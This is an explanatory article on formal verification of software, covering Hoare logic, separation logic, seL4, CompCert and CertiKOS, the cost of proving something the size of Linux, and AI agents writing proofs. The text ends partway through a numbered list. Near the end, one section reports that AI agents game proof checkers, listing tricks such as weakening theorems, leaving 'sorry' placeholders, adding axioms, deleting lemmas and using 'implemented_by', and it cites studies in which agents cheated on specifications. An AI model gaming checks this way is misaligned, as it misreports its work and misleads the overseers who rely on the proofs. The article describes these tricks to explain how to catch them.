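# Formal proof of correctness and safety for AI-written software at the scale of the Linux kernel and the Internet

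## What a proof about a program establishes

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program behaves as its designers intended. Someone writes a specification, which is a precise statement in a formal language of what the program must and must not do. Someone then writes a proof that the program always meets the specification, and a computer checks every step. Alan Turing argued this way about a particular program in 1949, and Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare turned the approach into a general system in the 1960s, as O'Hearn (2019) recounts in *Separation Logic*.

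For decades, formal proofs about programs took so much labour that people wrote them only for small systems. seL4, the best-known verified kernel (the core of an operating system, which controls memory, processes and devices), has about 10,000 lines of code, while the Linux kernel has more than 41 million. In 2026, AI agents began writing proofs in days where experts had taken months. It is now reasonable to ask whether anyone could verify software the size of Linux, or the software that runs the Internet, and what people would then know about its safety. Both answers depend on what such a proof establishes.

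Programmers usually gain confidence in a program by testing it. *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (Hoare, 1969) describes how they try particular cases, repair the program when a result is wrong, and after a reasonably wide variety of successes believe that it will always work. But the program may still fail on inputs they didn't try, and attackers look for those inputs. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has $2^{128}$ possible inputs, and a machine running a billion tests a second would need about $10^{22}$ years to try them all. A proof covers every input at once, just as algebra shows that $(a+b)^2 = a^2 + 2ab + b^2$ without anyone checking pairs of numbers.

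Any verification has four parts: the program, the specification, a model, and a machine-checked proof that connects them. The model is the mathematical description of the processor, language, devices or network that the program is assumed to run on. The result always has the same form:

> If the model and the other assumptions hold, then every execution of the program satisfies the specification.

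The assumptions matter even for addition. Hoare listed three things a computer might do when a sum exceeds the largest number it can store. It might abandon the program, return the largest number, or wrap around to zero. On a machine whose only integers are 0 to 3, 3 + 1 would then have no result, equal 3, or equal 0. A proof that relies on one of these behaviours may not hold on a machine with another. C makes this harder because its standard leaves signed integer overflow undefined. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* points out that people who verify existing code usually prove a theorem about a mathematical representation of it.

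The trusted base is everything that the proof does not establish but that must be right for the theorem to hold of the real system. Accounts differ on what it includes. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), an essay by a researcher who verifies compilers, says that once a verified compiler is in use, the trusted base contains only the specification and the proof checker, a small program that accepts or rejects a finished proof. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* also lists the hardware and the physical environment. The longer list is right for a deployed system, because a program proved correct for a model of a processor can still fail on a faulty processor. Hoare hoped to extend proof to the compiler and the circuits too, which would leave "a confidence limited only by the reliability of the electronics", but even that depended on describing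 the user's intentions rigorously.

### A buffer read, with and without its check

For example, a program might add up the first $n$ bytes of a buffer $b$, a row of $len$ memory cells numbered from 0 to $len-1$. The number $n$ comes from outside the program, perhaps in a network message, so it may be larger than $len$.

```
if n > len then m := len else m := n;
s := 0;  i := 0;
while i < m do
    s := s + b[i];
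    i := i + 1
```

The first line is the bounds check. A Hoare triple $\{P\}\ C\ \{Q\}$ means that if the precondition $P$ is true before the program $C$ runs, and $C$ finishes, then the postcondition $Q$ is true afterwards. (Hoare wrote it $P\{Q\}R$; the braces moved later.) Here

$$P:\quad n \ge 0 \ \text{ and } \ len \ge 0 \ \text{ and } \ b \text{ has exactly } len \text{ cells}$$

$$Q:\quad m = \min(n, len) \ \text{ and } \ s = \sum_{k=0}^{m-1} b[k]$$

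The model also requires the proof to show that $0 \le i < len$ holds whenever the program reads $b[i]$.

Assignments are easy to handle. If a condition must hold of $x$ after `x := f`, the same condition must hold of $f$ before it, so the prover works backwards through the code by substitution. Loops are harder, because nobody knows in advance how many passes there will be. Hoare's answer was a rule that *Fifty years of Hoare's Logic* (2019) gives in modern notation, here with $I$ for the condition that the loop preserves:

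$$\frac{\{I \land B\}\ S\ \{I\}}{\{I\}\ \mathbf{while}\ B\ \mathbf{do}\ S\ \{I \land \neg B\}}$$

If one pass of the loop body $S$ preserves $I$, then any number of passes preserves it. Such a condition, true at the start and preserved by every step, is an invariant. For the buffer program this one works:

$$I:\quad m = \min(n, len) \ \text{ and } \ 0 \le i \le m \ \text{ and } \ s = \sum_{k=0}^{i-1} b[k]$$

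The proof then has four steps.

1. At the start, $i$ and $s$ are both 0, and the sum of no bytes is 0. Neither $n$ nor $len$ is negative, so $0 \le m$. The invariant holds.
2. Inside the loop $i < m$, and $m \le len$. So $0 \le i < len$, and the read is legal.
3. Working backwards through one pass, the invariant will hold at the end if $i + 1 \le m$ and $s + b[i] = \sum_{k=0}^{i} b[k]$ hold at the beginning. The inequality follows from $i < m$. The equation is the invariant with $b[i]$ added to both sides.
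4. The loop stops when $i < m$ is false. Together with $i \le m$ this gives $i = m$, which turns the invariant into $Q$.

If `m := n` replaces the check, the invariant can record only that $m = n$. Step 2 then has to derive $i < len$ from $i < n$, which does not follow. With $len = 4$ and $n = 5$, the fifth pass reads $b[4]$, which belongs to something else. Tests would still pass if every message gave its true length. A missing check of this kind caused Heartbleed, the 2014 flaw that let strangers read the memory of web servers across the Internet.

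We can repair the proof either by restoring the check or by strengthening the precondition to $n \le len$ (and dropping the $\min$ from $Q$), which makes the unchecked program provably correct. Strengthening the precondition is legitimate and common in verified code, but it makes every caller responsible for ensuring that $n \le len$. If a caller is unverified, nobody has shown that it does so.

The proof also treats $s$ as an integer of unlimited size. On a machine that stores $s$ in 32 bits and wraps around on overflow, 16,843,009 bytes of value 255 add up to the largest value $s$ can hold, and one more such byte leaves $s$ at 254. The proof is still valid, but it doesn't describe this machine.

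### Four kinds of property

Memory safety, the weakest property people commonly prove, means that the program never reads or writes memory it is not allowed to use. Step 2 above is a memory-safety argument. The property still matters a great deal in practice, because memory-safety bugs make up 70 percent of all security vulnerabilities, according to *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* The Rust compiler enforces most of it automatically. Inside code marked "unsafe", however, the programmer is responsible for a small set of properties that the compiler cannot verify, as *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* explains. A memory-safe program can still be useless, as a version of the summing program that always returned 0 would be.

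A program is functionally correct if its behaviour always matches its full specification, which for the buffer means returning the right sum. O'Hearn illustrates the difference between the two properties with binary trees in memory. A proof that a routine deletes a tree without touching anything else only has to describe the memory as "some tree". A proof that another routine makes a faithful copy must also name the mathematical tree that the memory represents, so that the original can be compared with the copy.

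A liveness property requires that something eventually happens, and a Hoare triple does not establish one. Hoare's example divides $x$ by $y$ through repeated subtraction, with no precondition. If $y$ is 0, the program subtracts 0 for ever, but the theorem remains true because it concerns only runs that finish. Proving that a loop ends takes a further argument. In the buffer program, the argument is that $m - i$ falls by one on each pass and cannot go below zero. A kernel should never finish, so its liveness properties take forms such as "every request gets an answer". Proofs of these properties usually rest on assumptions about scheduling, for example that each process eventually gets a turn.

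Non-interference is the property that one party's secrets cannot affect what another party observes. It concerns pairs of executions. Any two with the same public inputs must look the same to the observer, even if their secrets differ. For the buffer program, changing the bytes beyond position $m$ must not change the caller's result. The model determines what counts as observable. If it has no clock, the proof can be valid even though the program leaks a password through the time it takes to reject a guess.

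This order of strength is only rough. Functional correctness normally implies memory safety, but a program that leaks no secrets may still never respond to a request.

### How tools divide the work

In the 1930s Kurt Gödel, Alonzo Church and Turing showed that no procedure can decide every mathematical statement. So no tool can always correctly determine whether an arbitrary program meets its specification. Somebody has to supply ideas such as the invariant above, or settle for less than a full proof.

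With a proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Isabelle, the user writes the proof, the tool fills in routine steps, and its proof checker examines the result. This line of tools goes back to Automath in 1967. The user can state almost any property and has to trust only a small amount of software. Lean has several independently written proof checkers, so a flaw in one may show up when another checks the same proof. The weakness of proof assistants has always been the labour of writing proofs.

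Verifiers such as Dafny, or Verus for Rust, automate much more. The programmer gives each function preconditions and postconditions ("requires" and "ensures" clauses in Verus) and adds loop invariants where needed. A verification-condition generator turns the code and annotations into logical formulas much like the four steps above, and an automatic solver tries to prove them. In *Verus*, Lattuada, Hance and colleagues present the tool as a way to prove functional correctness beyond what Rust's type system ensures.

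Automation can make proofs less stable and requires trusting more software. According to a June 2026 talk from the Lean project, Leonardo de Moura's solver Z3 caught thousands of defects at Microsoft, but its proofs about whole programs were too brittle because minor edits to the code broke them. De Moura started Lean in 2013 to merge automatic and interactive proving. The trusted base of a solver-based verifier also includes the generator and the solver, both large programs in which a mistake could let a false claim through. *VerusBelt* (Elbeheiry, Matsushita and Dreyer, 2026) gave the first semantic soundness proof for a significant subset of Verus. It shows that the subset's rules are sound, but the tool's implementation must still be trusted. The gap between the two families is narrowing. Some of Lean's newer automation borrows techniques from solvers and still produces a proof for the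 checker to examine, and in preliminary results a Dafny-style verifier built inside Lean was faster than Dafny on 24 of 27 benchmarks.

Bounded model checkers, such as CBMC for C, need no invariant. They unroll each loop a fixed number of times, translate the result into one large formula, and have a solver search for an input that violates the property. A single pass is enough to find a violation in the unchecked buffer program, which fails when $len = 0$ and $n = 1$. For the correct program, a bound of ten passes establishes that sums of up to ten bytes are right. This covers every execution only if the tool can also show that none goes past the bound. The user also has to trust the translation and the solver.

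### Keeping a large proof manageable

Four steps were enough for a proof about five lines of code. Nobody could write a single, undivided argument of that kind for a kernel, so people divide large proofs into parts, mainly using two techniques.

Refinement splits a proof by level of detail. The prover writes an abstract description of the behaviour and shows that the detailed program does only what the description allows. For a queue of messages, the abstract description is a list in which new messages join at the end and old ones leave from the front. The program stores the messages in an array $a$ of $N$ slots, with $h$ the position of the oldest message and $c$ the number waiting, so the list is $a[h], a[h+1], \ldots, a[h+c-1]$, with positions wrapping around at $N$. To add a message $x$, the program writes $x$ to slot $(h + c) \bmod N$ and increases $c$ by one. The prover must show that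 the memory now represents the old list with $x$ at the end. This is true if $c < N$, but if the queue is full, the write destroys the oldest message, and the proof fails until someone adds a check.

Once each operation passes such a test, induction over the steps shows that every execution of the array program matches some execution of the list, so later proofs can use the list instead of the array. Proofs like this can be chained from one level to the next, and CompCert, a verified compiler, extends the chain from C down to assembly code.

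If a refinement proof links a program to its description, every safety property of the description also holds for the program. "Safety property" is a technical term meaning that nothing of a listed kind ever happens, which is a much weaker claim than that a system is safe for people. Other properties, such as liveness and secrecy, may not carry over. A program that stays idle forever does only what the description allows, but it lacks liveness, which requires that certain things eventually happen. Secrecy can fail if the description permits a function to return any number, because the program may then return a number that encodes a user's password.

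Separation logic cuts a proof by memory. Its target is aliasing, where two pointers lead to the same cell, so that a write through one silently changes what the other finds. In ordinary Hoare logic every write then threatens every fact about memory. O'Hearn, John Reynolds and others added a new connective: $P * Q$ means that the memory splits into two separate parts, one satisfying $P$ and the other $Q$. Writing $x \mapsto v$ for "$x$ holds the address of a cell containing $v$", the formula $x \mapsto v * x \mapsto v$ is always false, because one cell cannot lie in both parts. The central rule is the frame rule, which MPI-SWS's *Basics of separation logic* writes as

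$$\frac{\{P\}\ C\ \{Q\}}{\{P * F\}\ C\ \{Q * F\}}$$

provided that $C$ does not modify any variable mentioned in $F$. If $C$ works correctly in a small memory, it works in a bigger one and leaves the extra part $F$ alone. This is sound because a proved triple in separation logic also guarantees that $C$, started in memory satisfying $P$, never touches anything outside it except cells it allocates itself.

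O'Hearn's tree-deleting routine shows how the frame rule saves work. It deletes the left subtree, then the right, then the root. During the first call, the right subtree and the root are the frame, and the rule establishes that they are unchanged without any extra proof. The routine's specification mentions only the tree, so a proof about any program that calls it can reuse the result, however large that program is. The same idea applies to concurrent programs, since two threads that own separate memory can each have their own proof. This is the main reason to think that the work needed for a proof need not explode with the size of the surrounding system.

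### The size of the target

The Linux source tree held 41,605,120 lines on 1 November 2026, according to a count by the news site Phoronix reported in *Linux 7.4's Merge Window is Huge* (Rudra, 2026). About 31.4 million of these are code, and the rest are comments and blank lines (Slashdot, *AI Makes Linux 7.4 Merge Window the Largest in Kernel History*, 2026). Only counts from the same tool show growth, because tools give different totals. OSTechNix, for example, measured 43 million lines for an earlier version by counting every line of every file. *Linux breaks through the 40 million line mark* (Leemhuis) notes that the tree had passed 20 million lines by mid-2015 and that more than half of the code is drivers. A proof about a driver needs a model of the particular device it controls. Rust's compiler helps with very little of the kernel so far, since version 6.19 had about 215 lines of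 C for every line of Rust, according to a count by an editor at the news site LWN (daroc, *Lines by C vs Rust*, 2026).

The Linux source code also keeps changing. New work enters during a "merge window" of about two weeks at the start of each release cycle. The window for version 7.4 brought in 19,671 commits, or recorded changes, breaking the record of 16,267 set by 7.3. The source code grew by about 455,000 lines, some 45 times the size of seL4. That line count somewhat overstates the problem, because about a third of the patch consisted of header files that list hardware registers for AMD graphics chips. Still, thousands of commits changed working code, and any of them could invalidate a proof about the function it changed.

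Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, attributes the surge mainly to AI tools, though he thinks the expectation of a long-term support release may have contributed slightly. *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever and delivers faster storage* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) counts 3,021 developers who contributed to that version. It also quotes the networking maintainer Jakub Kicinski, who guessed that AI had driven a third to a half of the 648 patches in his development stream and described the maintainers as "completely overwhelmed".

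Linux has one source tree and one person who decides what goes into it, but the Internet consists of tens of thousands of independently run networks, whose routers, name servers, browsers and encryption libraries come from many makers and change on many schedules. They share protocols, the published rules for the form and order of messages. A theorem about "the Internet" therefore has to be about something smaller, such as the design of one protocol, one program that implements it, or the configuration of one network. Its model has to allow for lost and reordered messages, and for participants that run other software or send false information. Proofs about different targets catch different errors. While engineers were still drafting TLS 1.3, the protocol that encrypts much of the web's traffic, formal verification helped find an attack in which an adversary could impersonate a client. The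 flaw was in the draft, so a program proved to follow that draft would have had it too.

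## Systems verified by hand and what they cost

The best evidence on how much work it takes to verify a kernel comes from seL4, because its developers recorded the labour that went into the proofs. seL4 is a microkernel that provides threads, memory protection, message passing and access control, and leaves drivers, file systems and networking to ordinary programs. The Trustworthy Systems group in Sydney created it and finished the first proof on 29 July 2009.

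### seL4, from specification to binary

Klein (2009) describes a proof that connects three descriptions of the kernel. The abstract specification, 4,900 lines of Isabelle, describes what the kernel does. The executable specification, 13,000 lines translated from a Haskell prototype, describes how it does it. The third is the C code, about 8,700 lines.

For example, the abstract specification lets the scheduler choose any ready thread, or the idle thread, to run next. The executable specification requires it to search the queues from the highest priority down and take the first thread that can run. The C code does the same search with pointers and fixed-size integers.

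The proof is a refinement, like the message queue described earlier. It uses a relation $R$ between abstract states $\sigma$ and concrete states $s$, and shows for every step of the concrete system that

$$R(\sigma, s) \ \text{ and }\ s \to s' \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \text{some } \sigma' \text{ has }\ \sigma \to \sigma' \ \text{ and }\ R(\sigma', s')$$

Proving refinement for the scheduler is easy at the top level, since the highest-priority thread is one of those the abstract specification permits. It is harder to show that the queues agree with the threads' own records of whether they can run. Refinements chain together, so the C code refines the abstract specification. The model lets user programs change any memory they can reach in any way, so the theorem covers malicious programs too. If its assumptions hold, the theorem also implies that the kernel never crashes or follows a null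 pointer, and that every system call returns.

One of those assumptions in 2009 was that the C compiler was correct. The team later removed it by using automatic tools to compare the compiled binary with the C code the proof covers. *Provably Trustworthy Systems* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2017) explains that a compiler bug would normally make this comparison fail, and the developers would then fix or avoid the bug.

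None of this shows that the specification is a good one, so the team also proved two security properties of the abstract specification, where proofs are much easier than in C. Integrity means that no program can change data without permission. Confidentiality, a form of non-interference, means that no program can read or infer another's data without permission. Both theorems assume that access rights are suitably assigned at the start. Extending the confidentiality proof to the C code took extra care, because refinement does not always preserve secrecy.

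### What the seL4 proofs leave out

Trustworthy Systems' *The Proof* lists what the theorems assume. About 600 lines of assembly and 1,200 lines of boot code must be correct. The hardware must work, the kernel must manage its caches correctly, and devices that write directly to memory must not overwrite the kernel. The model has no clock, so the confidentiality proof does not cover timing leaks.

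Bugs have turned up in these gaps. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) fixed a flaw that let a sufficiently privileged program crash the kernel on 32-bit Arm processors. Every earlier version had the flaw, even in verified configurations, because the proof assumes that cache maintenance is correct. The same release fixed a register leak between threads during context switches, which was also in code that the proof assumes is correct. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, version 17.0.0 followed an audit of unverified configurations and of code outside the proofs, and the AI company Anthropic reported several of the problems. The audit is good evidence that people should inspect a proof's assumptions as hard as attackers would, but weak evidence about the proved code, which it did not target.

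A proof also applies to a particular configuration. The table draws on the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* and 2026 announcements and, for the RISC-V binary proof, on Trustworthy Systems' *Proof that seL4 enforces confidentiality established for RISC-V* (2021).

| Configuration | Proved properties |
|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Functional correctness, integrity, confidentiality, binary correctness |
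| 32-bit Arm, able to host virtual machines | Functional correctness |
| 64-bit Arm, able to host virtual machines | Functional correctness, integrity, confidentiality |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Functional correctness, integrity, confidentiality, binary correctness |
| 64-bit RISC-V with real-time extensions | Functional correctness |
| 64-bit x86 | Functional correctness |

The company Proofcraft completed the 64-bit Arm confidentiality proof in the second half of 2026. It also finished the real-time proof on RISC-V that year and is porting it to 64-bit Arm.

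All these proofs are for a single processor core. Lewis (2024) noted this limit in *seL4 Multikernel Roadmap and Concurrency Verification*, in a footnote to the slogan "the world's most highly assured operating system kernel". Trustworthy Systems had put an earlier multicore proof on hold for lack of funding. The current plan is to verify a multikernel, in which each core runs its own copy of the kernel. In March, Heiser (2026) reported in *seL4* that this work was still in progress.

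### Counting the proof and the labour

Published counts of the seL4 proof range from 100,000 lines to over a million. In Klein's count, the proof linking the abstract specification to the executable one took 110,000 lines, and the proof linking the executable specification to the C code took 55,000. The usual figure of 200,000 also includes the framework, libraries and generated proofs. *Experience Report* (Klein, Derrin and Elphinstone, 2009) gives "more than 150,000", and *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives over 100,000. Both are consistent with Klein's breakdown, but neither is a full count. Heiser's "well over a million" also includes everything added since, including the security proofs and the proofs for other processors.

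The proof ratio is the number of lines of proof per line of verified source code. Dividing 200,000 lines of proof by 8,700 lines of code gives 23, the ratio people usually quote. But Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics* reports 7,500 lines of verified C, which raises the ratio to about 27. Leaving out the libraries and generated proofs lowers it to 22.

The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years. Nine went into tools, libraries and research that other projects could reuse, and the other 11 were specific to seL4. Designing and writing the kernel took only 2.2 person-years. Klein expected a similar proof for a new kernel to take 6.

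The seL4 team's argument that its verification was cheaper than conventional high-assurance certification is unreliable, because estimates of the certification cost differ tenfold. Klein used a rule of thumb of \$10,000 per line, or \$87 million for seL4. *Proof Statistics* gives \$1,000 per line for the same level of certification, or \$8.7 million.

Testing and student projects had found 16 defects in the C code before its verification began in earnest, and verification found another 144. Most were typos, misreadings of the specification, or code that nobody had updated after a change. For example, the Arm interrupt controller returns 0xFF when no interrupt is active, but one piece of code compared the result with zero. Many of these simple mistakes could crash the kernel or open a security hole.

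### CompCert and a test by random programs

CompCert, Xavier Leroy's verified C compiler, has a specification that is unusually easy to state. A compiler should not change what a program does. The theorem, called semantic preservation, is roughly this:

> If the source program has no undefined behaviour and the compiler produces an output, then every observable behaviour of the output is one that the source program allows.

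Observable behaviour means the program's input and output, and whether it finishes. The theorem does not cover programs with undefined behaviour. A compiler that rejected every program would also satisfy it, so users still need tests to show that CompCert compiles what they write. CompCert works in a series of passes between intermediate languages. Each pass has its own proof, and the proofs chain together as they do in seL4.

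*Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* gives CompCert's size as 42,000 lines of Rocq and the effort as about 3 person-years. Leroy (2009), in *Formal Verification of a Realistic Compiler*, reports that 14 percent of the lines are the compiler, 10 percent describe the languages, and 76 percent are proof. That is about 5 lines of proof per line of compiler, less than a quarter of seL4's ratio. The compiler's passes are mathematical functions written inside the proof assistant, which are much easier to reason about than C code that updates shared memory.

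In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen, Eide and Regehr tested CompCert alongside mainstream compilers. Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs that avoid undefined behaviour. They compiled each program with several compilers and ran the compiled versions. Any difference in output meant at least one compiler was wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code for some valid program.

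"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" reports six wrong-code bugs in CompCert's unverified front end. One made the compiler treat the comparison `-1 <= (1 && x)` as unsigned, so the result was 0 instead of 1. Two other bugs came from CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor. The model omitted the limit on the size of a number inside an instruction, so CompCert generated instructions with numbers too large to encode, which the assembler rejected.

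Leroy then extended the verified part to cover the conversions that had caused the front-end bugs. In about six processor-years of further testing, Csmith found no wrong-code bug in CompCert's development version. The same tests found errors in the optimisation passes of every other compiler, but none in CompCert's. This is probably the best evidence that a proof about a large program removes the bugs it covers.

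### CertiKOS and concurrency

Concurrency makes verification harder, since another core may change shared memory between any two instructions. Gu, Shao and colleagues (2016) verified CertiKOS, a multicore kernel of 6,500 lines of C and assembly, by hiding the interleaving of the cores' instructions one layer at a time.

A lock near the bottom works like the ticket machine in a shop. A core takes the next number with a single indivisible instruction and waits until a "now serving" counter reaches that number. When the core has finished with the shared data, it increases the counter. The proof shows that two cores never hold the lock at once. It also shows that every waiting core eventually gets the lock, provided that the hardware is fair and each holder releases the lock in bounded time.

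After that, proofs in the layer above treat acquiring the lock as one indivisible step. A queue protected by the lock becomes a plain list with indivisible operations, and the scheduler's proof uses that list with no reference to tickets.

Each core gets its own proof, in which a log of events represents the other cores' actions. The proof can assume that the other cores follow certain rules, such as touching the queue only while holding its lock, but it must show that its own core follows them too. A general theorem then combines the separate proofs into one about the whole machine.

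The model assumes that all cores see shared-memory operations in the same order. x86 processors delay writes in ways that break this assumption for some programs, so someone has to argue separately that the kernel's locking makes the difference harmless. Linux also has many data structures that cores read without taking a lock, and these are harder to cover with that argument.

### The HACMS helicopter

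The US defence research agency DARPA tested the practical value of such proofs in its HACMS programme (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems). One test vehicle was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. Engineers rebuilt its mission computer on seL4. They separated critical parts, such as flight planning, from Linux virtual machines running untrusted software, and gave those machines too few access rights to damage the rest of the system.

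The attackers were a professional "Red Team". Klein and colleagues report that the team started with full administrator access to a Linux virtual machine, as if it had already broken in from outside. It had six weeks, according to Hartnett's *Hacker-Proof Code Confirmed* (Quanta, 2016). The team tried to get out of the virtual machine and interfere with the rest of the vehicle, but failed. It had successfully attacked baseline versions of the programme's vehicles.

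The engineers changed the architecture at the same time as they introduced verified code, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that one team's failure doesn't prove that an attack is impossible. Still, the attackers began where most real attacks succeed, and the isolation held. The engineers had left Linux unverified, assumed that attackers would compromise it, and proved that seL4 would contain it.

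### Why the method stopped near ten thousand lines

seL4's programmers wrote the kernel's code to make it easier to verify. They used no `goto` statements, no calls through function pointers and no pointers to local variables. The kernel checks for interrupts at a few chosen points instead of allowing them anywhere, which removes most of the interleaving that CertiKOS had to handle. The only driver inside the kernel is for a timer. Klein found that these restrictions often improved the design. Linux, however, calls most of its drivers and file systems through function pointers, routinely uses `goto` to handle errors, and allows interrupts almost everywhere.

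A deeper problem is that many of a kernel's invariants concern all of its memory. The frame rule of separation logic saves work when each part's specification mentions only its own memory, but seL4's hardest invariants don't have that form. seL4 controls access with capabilities, unforgeable tokens that grant rights to an object. One invariant requires that if a "reply" capability for a thread exists anywhere in memory, that thread is waiting for a reply.

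Deletion is a good example. Before the kernel reuses a block of memory, it does one quick check to see whether the capability for that block has any descendants in the tree that records which capability came from which. If it has none, reuse is safe.

1. Every object that still refers to other objects has a capability somewhere in memory.
2. If that object lies inside the block, its capability must be a descendant of the block's capability.
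3. There are no descendants, so the block contains no such object.
4. Whenever one object refers to another, the kernel can find the first from the second. A leftover reference into the block would therefore have shown up.

The code compares one pointer, but its correctness depends on facts about the whole kernel that every other operation must preserve. The team proved more than 150 invariants, which took about 80 percent of the effort on the step from abstract to executable specification.

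Such invariants also make changes expensive. Klein recorded what several changes cost during the project:

| Change | Size of the change | Cost of repairing the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Local optimisations | Small | Low, roughly proportional to the change |
| System call that batches existing calls | One day to design and write | Under one person-week |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | Modified 12% of the Haskell code and added 37% | 1.5 to 2 person-years |
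| Reply capabilities | Under 5% of the code | About 1 person-year, 17% of the original proof effort |

Reply capabilities took so much proof work because the kernel creates and deletes them during ordinary message passing, and earlier proofs had relied on tight limits on when capabilities could be created or deleted. The number of changed lines is therefore a poor guide to how much proof a change will break.

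### How effort grows with size

Klein and colleagues found in the seL4 project's records that the size of a proof and the effort of writing it were linearly related, as were the size of a system call's specification and the size of its C code. But the length of a lemma's proof grew with the square of the size of its statement, which they measured by counting the definitions it involves. A quadratic curve explained between 69 and 94 percent of the variation within each of six projects, four of them parts of seL4.

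Heiser concludes that verification effort grows quadratically with the size of the specification. This may be right, but the data don't establish it. The quadratic result comes from comparing lemmas within a project, not whole systems. The coefficients varied widely between projects, and the fit was much weaker in most projects until the researchers left out definitions that the proof never used. A wider study of Isabelle's public archive found the pattern in only about 50 of about 200 entries, although proofs about software fitted best.

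Dividing a system into modules should help. If a specification of size $n$ costs $n^2$ to verify, Heiser notes, then splitting it into $k$ equal and independent parts costs

$$k \left(\frac{n}{k}\right)^2 = \frac{n^2}{k}$$

He calls this highly optimistic, because interfaces add to the specification. seL4's functions depend heavily on one another, so it has little internal modularity.

Better languages also reduce the effort of verification. The compiler for the language Cogent generates C code together with a proof that the C matches the source. Klein and colleagues estimate that Cogent cut verification effort by a third to a half for file-system code. However, they verified only two operations of one file system, and Cogent reduces this effort partly by leaving out loops and recursion.

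### From seL4 to Linux

Linux has about 31.4 million lines of code, or 3,609 times as many as seL4. At 23 lines of proof per line of code, a proof of all of it would have about 720 million lines. The labour depends on which of seL4's figures we scale up:

| Assumption | Person-years for Linux |
|---|---|
| Linear, from all 20 person-years of proof work | 72,000 |
| Linear, from the 11 specific to seL4 | 40,000 |
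| Linear, from the 6 that Klein expected for a repeat | 22,000 |
| Quadratic, from the 11 specific to seL4 | 143 million |

The 3,021 developers who contributed to Linux 7.3 would need about 24 years to complete 72,000 person-years of proof, if they all became proof experts and did nothing else. The code would also have to stop changing. At the same rate per line, the 455,000 lines added in the 7.4 merge window would need about 1,050 person-years of proof, although many are comments or lists of hardware registers.

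The linear figures could easily be much too low. The quadratic rule gives the same figures only if Linux splits into 3,609 independent modules the size of seL4 and the interfaces between them need no extra specification. Linux isn't built that way, and its core code runs on many processors at once and uses C features that the seL4 team banned. Its drivers need models of thousands of devices, and most of its internal behaviour has no written specification.

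They could also be much too high. Microkernels are unusually dense because their designers move everything simple out of them, whereas much of Linux consists of drivers that resemble one another and interact little. Any one machine uses only a fraction of these drivers. Some of the code is also larger than a particular purpose requires. Heiser reports that a fast Ethernet driver for LionsOS, an operating system built on seL4, has 569 lines, while the Linux driver for the same device has 4,775. Memory safety alone would also require far less proof than functional correctness.

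Every figure in the table also assumes that people write the proofs at the pace of the seL4 team, about 10,000 lines per person-year.

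## How AI agents write proofs

An AI agent here means an AI model that a program runs in a loop, with tools for reading files, editing them and running commands. Agents write proofs much faster than the seL4 team did. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026), Paraskevopoulou reports that an agent wrote a 7,800-line Rocq proof in about 96 hours. At the seL4 team's pace, that many lines would take one person about nine months.

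### Propose, check, revise

*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) describes a simple version of this loop. The paper's system, Aria, gives one lemma at a time to Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent.

1. The agent reads the lemma's statement, the definitions it uses and the lemmas before it.
2. It writes a proof as a series of tactics, commands that either finish the current goal or replace it with simpler ones.
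3. Rocq runs the tactics in order. If one fails, Aria returns the line number, the error message and the goal that remained at that point.
4. The agent revises the proof and tries again, up to 30 times.

Suppose the lemma is that "P and Q" implies "Q and P". One tactic names the assumptions, HP for P and HQ for Q. Another splits the goal into two, Q and P. If the agent then offers HP as a proof of Q, Rocq rejects the step and reports that HP proves P, but the goal was Q. The agent replaces HP with HQ. Some tactics would run forever, so Aria stops any that takes more than 300 seconds and reports the timeout as an error.

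Longer proofs need helper lemmas. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) presents EasyProver, a Lean system in which an agent can start other agents to prove these lemmas. Each new agent begins with an empty context (the text an AI model can work with at one time) and returns only its result, so its failed attempts don't clutter the context of the agent that started it. The hardest proofs used more than 300 of these agents. EasyProver's agents can also search the library for useful lemmas, try many tactics in parallel, or try to disprove a statement to avoid wasting effort on proving a false one.

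### What the checker does not catch

A wrong guess in this loop costs only time and computing, because the proof checker rejects it. This suits AI models, which often produce plausible mistakes. But the checker only determines whether a proof establishes a given statement from given definitions and axioms. Several kinds of error can get past it:

- The agent may weaken the theorem. For the buffer program, it could add the assumption $n \le len$ and then "prove" the version with no bounds check.
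- It may leave a placeholder, such as `sorry` in Lean or `Admitted` in Rocq, which lets a file compile with an unfinished proof.
- It may add the goal as an axiom, a statement that the checker accepts without proof.
- It may delete a lemma that it was supposed to prove.
- It may separate the program from the theorem. Lean's `implemented_by` option makes the computer run different code from the code that the theorem describes.
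- The definitions or the specification may be wrong from the start.

*Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (Yao, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) reports that general coding agents added axioms and weakened or rewrote theorems when problems were hard. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on whole repositories. Of the specifications that the strongest agent left unfinished, the grader rejected 14 percent because the agent had cheated on them.

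Simple precautions stop most of this. EasyProver freezes the file up to and including the theorem's statement, so the agent can change only the proof. A separate program then rejects any `sorry` and any axiom that is not on an approved list. Neither precaution can fix a statement that was already wrong.

### Searching over proof states

He and colleagues give the AI model a narrower job. Their Isabelle system asks it for one proof step at a time, while an ordinary search program decides which unfinished proof to continue. To train the AI model, they replayed 26,081 seL4 theorems and recorded the goal before every step, which gave 181,887 pairs of a goal and the step an expert took. They used these to fine-tune small AI models, the larger of which was Mistral-7B. Each round of the search then works as follows:

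1. The program picks up to five promising unfinished proofs and asks the AI model for 128 possible next steps for each.
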